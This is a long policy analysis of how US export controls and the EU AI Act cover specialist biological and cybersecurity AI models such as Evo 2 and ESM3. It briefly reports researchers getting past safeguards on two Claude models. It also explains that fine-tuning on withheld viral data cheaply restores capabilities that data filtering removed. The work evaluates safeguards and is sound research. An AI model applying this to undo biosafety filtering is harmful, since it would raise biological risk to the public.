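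According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a later order by Trump renewed one biosecurity measure, the requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. This screening does not give the government any information about the models themselves.

The next federal order to define a class of advanced models based the definition on cybersecurity ability, not compute or biology. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026, directed the head of the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which AI models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary,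 and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. A specialist cybersecurity model of any size could qualify if it performed well enough, but dangerous biological abilities would not make a protein model qualify. Officials finished the framework in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it.

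## 2025 and after: export controls on model weights and narrow AI software

Five days before President Trump revoked Order 14110, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It went well beyond reporting by requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced AI models abroad. Commerce never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. A specialist model now needs an export licence only if it fits an older entry on the control list, or if the destination, the customer or the customer's intended use requires one.

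### How export control classifies an item

A 2018 statute lets the US Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and require licences for exporting them, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Each entry has a five-character code. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which in export law means information needed to make or use something. A D in place of the E would mean software. The exporter looks for an entry that matches the item, then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. Items that match no entry are labelled EAR99 and can go to most customers in most countries without a licence.

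An export can still need a licence because of the buyer's purpose, under a "catch-all" control. An exporter who knows that a customer will use an item to develop chemical or biological weapons must get a licence, whatever the item is, and being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. Commerce can also inform a company that particular exports need a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

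If a laboratory in Boston shares controlled technology with a visiting scientist from abroad, US law treats this as an export to the scientist's country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. This is called a deemed export.

The most important limit for scientific models is the exclusion for published material. The regulations do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, apart from narrow exceptions such as some encryption software. Posting a file on a public website counts as publication, so the catch-all licence requirement no longer applies to it, although a separate provision restricts Americans from knowingly supporting a weapons programme.

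### What the diffusion rule covered

The new entry, 4E091, covered every value that a model learns in training, if the training took 10^26 operations or more. Exporters needed a licence for any destination, and Commerce would normally refuse one except for 18 listed destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, where it would normally approve. Companies headquartered in those places or in the United States could often receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The entry also covered some weights produced abroad. The National Law Review quotes a provision for those made in facilities that depend on controlled chips. Customers who used a model over the internet, without receiving its weights, faced no new restrictions.

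The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. It chose a threshold of 10^26 operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would achieve little. It excluded open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for now. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them.

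A specialist model nevertheless appears in the bureau's own account of the danger. One of its examples is a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which might help non-experts produce weapons. Yet even xTrimoPGLM, the large Chinese protein model, was far below the threshold. To reach 10^26 operations by training once on all 1.4 trillion tokens of known protein sequences, a developer would need a model with

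P ≈ C / (6 × D) = 10^26 / (6 × 1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^13

parameters. That is about 12 trillion, or 120 times as many as xTrimoPGLM has. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, the computing would cost about $70 million.

A developer could reach the threshold with fewer parameters by training on the same data more than once or by adding DNA sequences. At the growth rate Epoch AI had measured, a successor to xTrimoPGLM would have crossed the threshold in a little over two years. But 4E091 would not have covered even that successor if its developer had published the weights, as most developers of biological models do.

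A specialist model would have met the threshold more easily if it was built on a large closed model. The rule added any fine-tuning to the original training, so a cybersecurity or biology model made from a closed model trained with 10^26 operations would have needed a licence however little fine-tuning it received. A specialist model made by giving an open model a relatively small amount of extra training would not have come under the rule.

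### US policy on weights by late 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO noticed that Commerce had "announced" a rescission in one version of the press release and "initiated" one in another. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists 4E091 among the provisions that the new rule removes.

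The November rule mainly covers chips. For example, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An A100 has a total processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992, so about 2,400 of them reach the threshold. The developers of xTrimoPGLM used 768. A foreign data centre could rent 768 A100s to a Chinese laboratory and stay below the threshold, as long as it didn't also serve many other such customers.

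Five months earlier, Commerce had restricted two closed models without relying on 4E091. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an is-informed letter of 12 June to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards on the cybersecurity abilities of its Mythos and Fable models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Commerce exempted those employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the limits on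 both models.

Mythos and Fable are general models, but Commerce based the letter on their capabilities rather than their training compute, so it could send a similar letter about a closed specialist model of any size. It is uncertain whether such a letter would survive in court. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which implies that it lacked that power. The letter also did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, as the legal definition of technology requires. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish technical criteria in 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified, so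 that other developers would know in advance which models concern it.

### Older entries that might cover a specialist model

Entry 2D352, which Commerce added in 2021, comes closest in wording to describing a biological design tool. It covers software designed for certain machines that synthesize or assemble DNA and RNA, if the software can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. The entry could cover an AI design feature that a manufacturer built into its machine's operating software. It does not cover a protein-design model on its own, because the model is not made for a particular machine and can only propose amino acid sequences, not build anything. It is also unclear whether weights sent without a program count as software, since the diffusion rule classed them as technology.

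Other entries cover technology for listed pathogens, toxins and chemicals. The main one, 1E001, covers information "required" to develop or produce them, which the regulations define narrowly as information peculiarly responsible for the characteristics that put the item on the list. A model trained on millions of ordinary proteins would rarely meet that test. A model tuned to design versions of one listed toxin might, and so might a particular output from a general protein model, even if the model itself is uncontrolled. These entries also cover only listed agents, so a sufficiently new design could fall outside all of them.

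The export control entries relevant to cybersecurity come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Since 2013 its list has included software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade or defeat a device's defences to extract data or change how it runs. The list leaves out intrusion software itself but includes technology for developing it, with exceptions for people who report flaws or respond to attacks. A model fine-tuned to find and repair mistakes in code would normally be outside these entries, while one fine-tuned to produce and launch attacks could fall within them. The entries are difficult to apply because they depend on what a developer designed a model for, and one model may be able to do both.

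### The Australia Group and the EU

The Australia Group's common control lists have no legal force of their own, and each member applies them through national law. The wording of 2D352 follows a decision by the Group, so exporters in other member countries should face much the same test.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation binds all member states, and its main annex combines the lists of the Australia Group, Wassenaar and similar forums. A protein-design model is therefore as unlikely to be listed in Europe as in the United States. Under the EU's catch-all control, which differs slightly from the US one, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities say it may be meant for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who already knows this must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation. A separate catch-all covers unlisted cyber-surveillance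 tools that might be used for repression.

The regulation treats emailing a file out of the EU as an export. It has no general equivalent of the American deemed export, so a Dutch laboratory can usually share unlisted technology with a foreign colleague in the same building. However, it restricts technical assistance that would support a weapons programme, even when the recipient is only visiting the EU. The EU also exempts software and technology in the public domain, but the exemption is in notes to the control list, so it is less clear than in US law that publication also removes an item from the catch-all control.

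### Classifying a protein-design model

Suppose an American university trains the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost example to design proteins. It posts the weights on a public website and lets anyone copy and share them. Because the weights are published, the university needs no licence and has no duty under these rules to find out who downloads them.

If a company then sells the same file privately to a customer abroad, it needs no licence for the weights, despite the price and the private contract, because the public can still get identical weights for free.

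If the company first fine-tunes the model on its own laboratory data, however, the new weights are unpublished, so the regulations apply and the company has to classify them. 4E091 does not apply because Commerce has removed it, and the original training was far below its threshold anyway. The model was not designed for a DNA synthesizer, and unless the company tuned it towards a listed agent, its weights are not peculiarly responsible for making one, so they are classified as EAR99.

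The company must still check the country against embargoes, the customer against lists of restricted parties, and the purpose against the catch-all controls. It could normally send the weights to an ordinary drug company in Switzerland without a licence, but it would need one for a buyer it knew was working on biological weapons. If the buyer's purpose is vague, the company must not ignore warning signs. These steps do not require it to test what the model can do.

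The company might instead keep the weights on its own computers and let the customer send requests. Under Commerce's older advice this is not an export, although the June 2026 letter treated it as a possible one. The company would also have to consider whether any of the model's answers were themselves controlled technology.

### Closed weights and open ones

Supporters of controls on weights argue that a large closed model is hard to replace. Anyone who steals the weights permanently gains all of the model's capabilities, while the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that an adversary without them would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own model. The few companies with such models also guard them closely. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but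 argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

This is a good argument for a model that costs $70 million or more to train, but a much weaker one for the university's model, which cost about $30,000 in computing. A customer who could not get a licence might train a similar model, or download an open one and adapt it.

*The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that 4E091 was meant to control AI weights but exempted most of them. It compares this to guarding a factory whose blueprints are online. It adds that constitutional protection for code as speech is an obstacle to restricting published weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is less sure that weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

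Controls on closed weights can also burden research. The diffusion rule exempted deemed exports to people employed by organisations based in the United States or the 18 listed destinations, so most foreign staff could have kept working on a controlled model. The Anthropic letter at first had no such exemption. A university laboratory under similar terms would have to exclude its foreign students or apply for licences. If a lower threshold brought protein models under the rules, a laboratory's easiest way to avoid the controls would be to publish the weights. A laboratory that shared its model only with vetted users, and forbade them to pass it on, would still be subject to export controls.

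## 2025 and 2026: what surveys found about uncovered biological models

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, American developers of biological AI models no longer had to tell the government what they were training. Most public knowledge of these models now comes from researchers who search the scientific literature for them. They have found more than a thousand, very few of which have any safeguard, but they know much less about which ones are dangerous.

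### How the Global Risk Index rated 57 tools

Webster and colleagues published the most detailed ranking, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, in 2025. It was a joint project of the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026) explained the method in webinar slides titled *Global Risk Index*.

The team divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, small-molecule design, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It found 890 tools through a literature search, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 through targeted searches, for a total of 1,131. Some accounts of the Index give the total as 1,107. The team then shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of them to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities that could be misused.

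Assessors scored each of the 57 tools on what someone could misuse it to do, how mature it was and how easy it was to obtain, and mapped the stages of developing a biological weapon at which it might help. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (needing case-by-case review). The other 29 needed no immediate action.

Eight of the 13 Red tools, or 61.5 per cent, were fully open source. This share is partly a product of the method, because easy access counts towards a tool's rating. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the Index also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. This is better evidence about developers' behaviour, and suggests that they were no more likely to restrict a worrying tool than a harmless one.

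### A hidden list and no hands-on tests

The 23 per cent share rated Red applies only to the 57 tools that the team chose for variety from a shortlist of tools that already looked advanced. The team did not score the other 1,074. The 13 tools rated Red are about 1 per cent of the full list, so the true share that would deserve a Red rating is at least that, but the Index gives no way to estimate how much higher it is.

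The ratings are also based on reading about the tools. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and descriptive, and Zakaria's slides recommend urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools. A Red rating is therefore a reason to test a tool, but it does not show that the tool would work for an attacker.

Outsiders cannot check the ratings, because Webster and colleagues did not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, thought this was a deliberate and sensible precaution, since a ranked list could guide people who want to misuse the tools. Without the names, however, they could not directly compare the Index's protein-engineering tools with American and British rules, and had to assemble a substitute list from Epoch AI's databases. They could link only 103 of 361 models to a country, and found that ProteinMPNN,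 an influential protein-design tool, was missing.

Training compute is not among the criteria in Zakaria's slides. Very few biological models are known to exceed 10^23 FLOP, so most of the 13 Red tools are probably below every compute threshold governments have set, but nobody without the list can confirm this. RAND is building a successor that will add new tools as they appear. It will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted government users.

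### Few safeguards, and a dispute about openness

In February 2026, Atanasov, Zanichelli and Denain published a larger and simpler survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. They searched for papers that introduced a biological model after September 2024, got about 34,000 results, and used language models to filter them and extract details. This left 1,196 models, including the leading general language models, which can also do biology.

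Only 3.2 per cent of the models had any documented safeguard, such as restricted access, filtering of harmful outputs or the removal of dangerous sequences from the training data. More than half of these were the leading language models. Among the rest, the share was 1.4 per cent, or about 17 models. Even fewer models, 2.5 per cent of the total, had a risk assessment before release, and most of these were also language models.

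Epoch AI manually checked every model that appeared to have a safeguard, but relied on AI alone for most of the others. This would remove false positives but could miss some safeguards, so the true share of models with safeguards may be a little higher. The survey also covers only published models, and pharmaceutical companies may protect their private ones better. Neither limitation is likely to change the result much for models that anyone can download.

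The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review prepared for governments, presents a similar picture but relies on largely the same evidence, so its agreement with the other surveys is weaker confirmation than it looks. Its figures of 23 and 61.5 per cent come from the Global Risk Index. It also cites a finding that 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had safeguards. This closely resembles the result of an earlier Epoch AI survey, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which counted more than 360 models and found safeguards in fewer than 3 per cent, though more often in the most capable ones.

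The sources disagree about how many biological AI models have open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that most biological AI tools are open-weight, and Epoch AI's 2024 study of sequence models found the same. In the 2026 survey, only 23 per cent of models had open weights, although 58 per cent came with the code to run them and 46 per cent with their training data. The most likely explanation is that the samples differed. The 2024 study drew partly on popular downloads, while the 2026 survey included hundreds of obscure papers whose authors may never have posted a trained model. Withholding a small model's weights also achieves little when its code and training data are public.

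About one in five of the 1,196 models were built on another developer's model. The most common base was ESM-2, Meta's open family of protein models, which researchers had used to build 58 others. Even the largest ESM-2 model took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, so a compute threshold at or above that level would also fail to cover the models that other biologists rely on most.

### Evo 2, a large open model with a gap in its data

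Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models and one of the few whose developer took precautions. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it with open weights in February 2025. It learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, and can predict the effect of a mutation or write new sequences up to a million letters long. The largest version has 40 billion parameters. Each letter is one token, so the usual formula gives

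C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula is only approximate here, because Evo 2 is not a standard transformer. The result is about 22 times the biological threshold in Executive Order 14110, but President Trump had revoked the order a month before Evo 2's release. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is between four and five times as high as the result, and the 10^26 threshold in California's law is about 46 times as high.

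The institute assessed the risks before release and excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, from the training data. It kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. It did this so that the model would perform poorly on the kind of virus that could start a pandemic. This safeguard suits an open release better than most, because users cannot simply switch off a filter that was applied to the training data.

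The gap might not last, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposed testing Evo 2 before and after such training on how well it models viral sequences and predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. Black and colleagues (2025) trained it on some of the viral genomes excluded from its original training data. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the resulting model had a modest ability to identify variants of one known virus that evade immunity. The exclusion had not prevented this, but nobody could say how much effect it had originally had, because no unfiltered Evo 2 existed for comparison.

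Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a different model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included UK AI Security Institute staff, trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse on viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models. Most of it was in a single family of viruses, and there was almost none in some other families.

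Further training on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance. At every model size where Maiwald and colleagues measured the compute this required, it was less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training. Data filtering therefore helps against accidental discovery and against someone who uses an open model without training it further, but it offers little protection from a competent team that has the relevant data. ESM-2 is a protein model and Evo 2 is a DNA model, so the exact figures may not apply to both.

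### Does more compute make a more capable model?

The same experiment provides some of the best evidence on how training compute affects the performance of biological models. All the models were trained on 315 billion tokens, so by the usual formula, training took about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP for the smallest, with 8 million parameters, and about 5.7 × 10^21 for the largest, with 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues used each model to rank mutations by their effects and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

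From the smallest model to the largest, the average score rose by 0.20 on viral proteins and 0.23 on the rest. Within one family of models, more compute did bring more ability, and all of the improvement came far below the lowest threshold. When the training data contained no viral proteins, the score on viral proteins rose by only 0.07, so two models with the same training compute differed substantially in the ability that matters for biosecurity.

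Compute seems to matter even less in comparisons between model families. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran (2026) reports that large biological foundation models still generalise poorly, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations or handling cases unlike their training data, and that purpose-built tools still beat them on specific tasks. As an example, Teran cites a benchmark of DNA models published in *Nature Communications* in November 2025. General-purpose models did worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and at finding the mutations that change it, although fine-tuning might close the gap.

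Like most biology benchmarks, this one does not measure danger. It is reassuring that the largest models, which a regulatory threshold is most likely to cover, perform poorly on viral mutations. But a purpose-built tool that performs better on them will usually be smaller and even further below the threshold.

Atanasov, Zanichelli and Denain reached a similar view in their survey for Epoch AI, whose work on AI usually centres on compute. They concluded that the supply and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a LessWrong essay, also notes that in several classes of biological model, larger models do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

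The early-warning argument for a compute threshold is also somewhat weaker now. It relied on Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of fast growth in training compute, but Villalobos and Atanasov looked at a broader set of models and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, followed by a relative slowdown.

### Sixteen new viruses that infect bacteria

In September 2025, researchers reported using Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, with the small, well-studied phage ΦX174 as a template. They made the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Until then, AI had designed only parts of organisms, such as single proteins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as the first use of generative AI for genome-scale design.

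Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who in 2023 helped set out why biological tools are hard to govern, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the result was a step change. Moulange said that the most unusual genome differed by about 7 per cent from anything known in nature, and that the new viruses outperformed the best natural ones. Moulange also called it progress in a "very narrow subdomain" of biology.

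ΦX174 has one of the smallest genomes that biologists study, and its relatives were in the training data. The new viruses attack bacteria and cannot infect people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Such a pathogen would need to multiply in people and spread between them, among other properties, and a genome can be new without having any of these. The ΦX174 experiment does refute the claim that current models cannot write a working viral genome.

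### How much the tools would help an attacker

The best-known sceptical assessment, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, predates the bacteriophage result. Peppin and colleagues released it in December 2024 and presented it at a conference in Athens the following June. They reviewed research on two routes to harm: people getting information from language models, and people using biological tools to make something new. They found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about current models. They still thought specialist biological models deserved more attention than general ones.

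*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts them with Brent and McKelvey (2025) and Luckey and colleagues (2025), who think AI tools are very likely to give malicious actors significant help. Moulange shares this second view, arguing that human engineering regularly surpasses nature and that AI could help even a state weapons programme do so. Besides the bacteriophages, Moulange cites a Microsoft study that used open protein-design tools to reveal a weakness in the screening software DNA makers use. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could only predict whether the designs would work. The study prompted work on better screening.

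Much of the disagreement is still about the practical skill needed to make and test a design. Moulange argues that AI is lowering this barrier too, and cites a test in which the best language model answered 44 per cent of difficult laboratory-troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 22 per cent for virologists working in their own specialities. Results from trials with novices are less clear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a randomised trial with 153 participants in which language models did not significantly improve success at laboratory tasks. It also describes a 2026 study in which novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet.

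These trials tested chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about biological models. They suggest that AI currently helps more with design than with physical work, which fits the view that biological tools would mainly benefit people who already have a laboratory. General AI agents could change this by operating the tools for beginners. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines this possibility for the AI industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on how much easier such agents make the tools to use.

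Several expert groups take a position between the two camps. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) summarises the National Academies study that Order 14110 had commissioned. The study found that biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. In August 2026, Steph Guerra of RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that capabilities were advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra also said that open-source biological tools and data were more concerning than companies' private ones.

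As sceptics say, no published evidence shows a biological model making an attack on people more likely to succeed. This would be more reassuring if many people had looked. The most direct experiments could violate the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and the permitted ones are slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting where one participant pointed out that policymakers were relying on research published in 2024 about AI models created in 2022.

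## The EU AI Act from 2024: are scientific models general-purpose AI?

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce biological risks. The developer of a biological AI model has no such duty unless the model is general-purpose. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published guidelines in July 2025 that strongly suggest biological models are not general-purpose, although the Act's wording could be read to mean that some are.

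### What the Act means by general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, but it excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

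A large protein model easily meets the third requirement, since other software can rank its output, check it or pass it to a laboratory. The first two are harder to judge because the Act does not define generality. A model might perform a dozen different tasks, all involving proteins, and Article 3(63) does not specify whether a dozen tasks in one field count as a wide range.

The recitals in the EU AI Act's preamble help to interpret its articles but impose no duties of their own. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Many protein models are trained by self-supervision, filling in hidden parts of sequences. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose models because they can flexibly produce content such as text, audio, images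 or video. Protein sequences are not on that list, but the list is not exhaustive. The recitals alone would not exclude a billion-parameter model trained only on biological data.

The Act places fairly light duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, they must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

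### The Commission's test for generality

Under the "indicative criterion" in paragraph 17 of the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or generate images or video from text. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality, but chose it partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number.

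The threshold is Recital 98's billion parameters converted into compute. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters, got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and settled on 10^23. Seven were language models and one generated images. This matters for biology, because language models learn from far more data. To reach 10^23 FLOP, a model with exactly a billion parameters needs

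D ≈ C / (6 × P) = 10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

training tokens, or about 17 trillion. Developers of small language models now use that much text. A protein model would have to go through all 1.4 trillion tokens of known protein sequences about twelve times. A biological model can therefore have the billion parameters that Recital 98 mentions and still be far below the Commission's threshold.

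The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation in spring 2025. Its earlier draft had based the threshold partly on models below 10^23 FLOP that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research. The Commission dropped these models because it considered them unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. Many biological models come from academic groups and research non-profits.

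Paragraph 19 explains the second part of the criterion. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission believes that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of capabilities, but their output is flexible enough for many tasks. Text includes computer code, so a cybersecurity model that writes code and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would meet both parts.

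Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the criterion is "exceptionally" not general-purpose if it lacks generality or can do only a narrow range of tasks. A model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose, also exceptionally, if it has the generality and range that Article 3(63) requires.

The guidelines illustrate this with hypothetical models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. One transcribes speech, one sharpens images, one plays chess or video games, one composes songs, and one models "weather patterns or physical systems". All are outside the definition if they can do only a narrow set of tasks well. None involves biology or chemistry, but the weather model comes closest because it is a large scientific model that learns from measurements and does not produce language.

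The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. A developer whose protein model does not write text has little reason to take on the duties voluntarily.

### Systemic risk, and why biological models rarely get that far

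One of the two ways a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk class is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception.

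The other way is designation by the Commission, which can decide under Article 51(1)(b) that a model below 10^25 FLOP has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

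Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider. A summary by RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the training compute. The annex also lists the kinds of input and output a model handles, with biological sequences as an example. This suggests that the drafters were thinking about biological risk, but it does not prove that they meant to cover models that handle only such sequences, because a chatbot can also learn to read DNA.

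Article 51(1) applies only to "a general-purpose AI model". The Commission can waive the compute threshold but not the requirement of generality, so it could not designate a narrow model even if it had strong evidence that the model could help design a dangerous pathogen.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, points out that the guidelines' apparent exclusion of biological models fits badly with the Act's own concerns. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's duties, treats biological attacks as a systemic risk, covering increases in both their number and their severity. Hopkins associates the increase in severity with biological models alone. In January 2025, before the guidelines existed, Richard Moulange, Cassidy Nelson and a third co-author had found that foundation models for a single domain were hard to fit into the Act.

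### ESM3 and a misplaced compute figure

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues examined this question for one model in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, having trained it on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. Users can enter any mixture of the three and have the model fill in the rest. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, used it to design a working fluorescent protein that was only 58 per cent identical to the nearest known one. Anyone can download the smallest of ESM3's three sizes, while EvolutionaryScale offered the other two through its own servers, with safety filtering.

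Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about eleven times the Commission's threshold. They also give 771 billion training tokens, and these numbers do not fit together:

C ≈ 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is about 165 times less than they report. The formula works well for protein language models. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) uses it for a version of ESM-2 with 150 million parameters. With the paper's inputs, the formula gives about 9.2 × 10^20 FLOP, close to the 1.0 × 10^21 from a separate estimate based on a similar model.

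Hayes and colleagues give the figure of 1.07 × 10^24 for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. The supplement to the version in *Science*, Hayes (2025), confirms this by listing each model size separately. Their count of 771 billion tokens is for unique tokens, some of which the model saw more than once.

| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 FLOP |
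|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open weights | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 times below |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 4 times below |
| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above |

The correction matters most for the open version, which Qureshi and colleagues chose to study because it was the easiest for a malicious user to copy and run. It fails both parts of paragraph 17, not only the language part as they thought, so the Commission could not include it just by reading "language" more broadly. The provider also cannot be required to add the three sizes together, because each had its own training run. The correction does not affect the argument from Recital 98, because the open version has more than a billion parameters.

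The choice of ESM3 version also affects how dangerous the model looks. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged from the model's documentation that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though they call their ratings subjective. They correctly say that all three versions share the same core functions, but the versions differ greatly in performance. Hayes tested them on difficult design tasks that required particular atoms to end up in particular places. After further tuning, the large version solved 66 per cent of the tasks within 128 attempts and the small one 19 per cent.

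EvolutionaryScale had also filtered viral proteins out of the open version's training data. On the 0-to-1 scale for ranking the effects of mutations, this lowered its score on viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, about the same as a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another. Its score on other proteins fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. A competent team could probably undo much of this with further training, as Maiwald and colleagues did with ESM-2. Still, the version that is easiest to obtain is also the weakest and the least capable with viral proteins.

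### The large version of ESM3 under the Act

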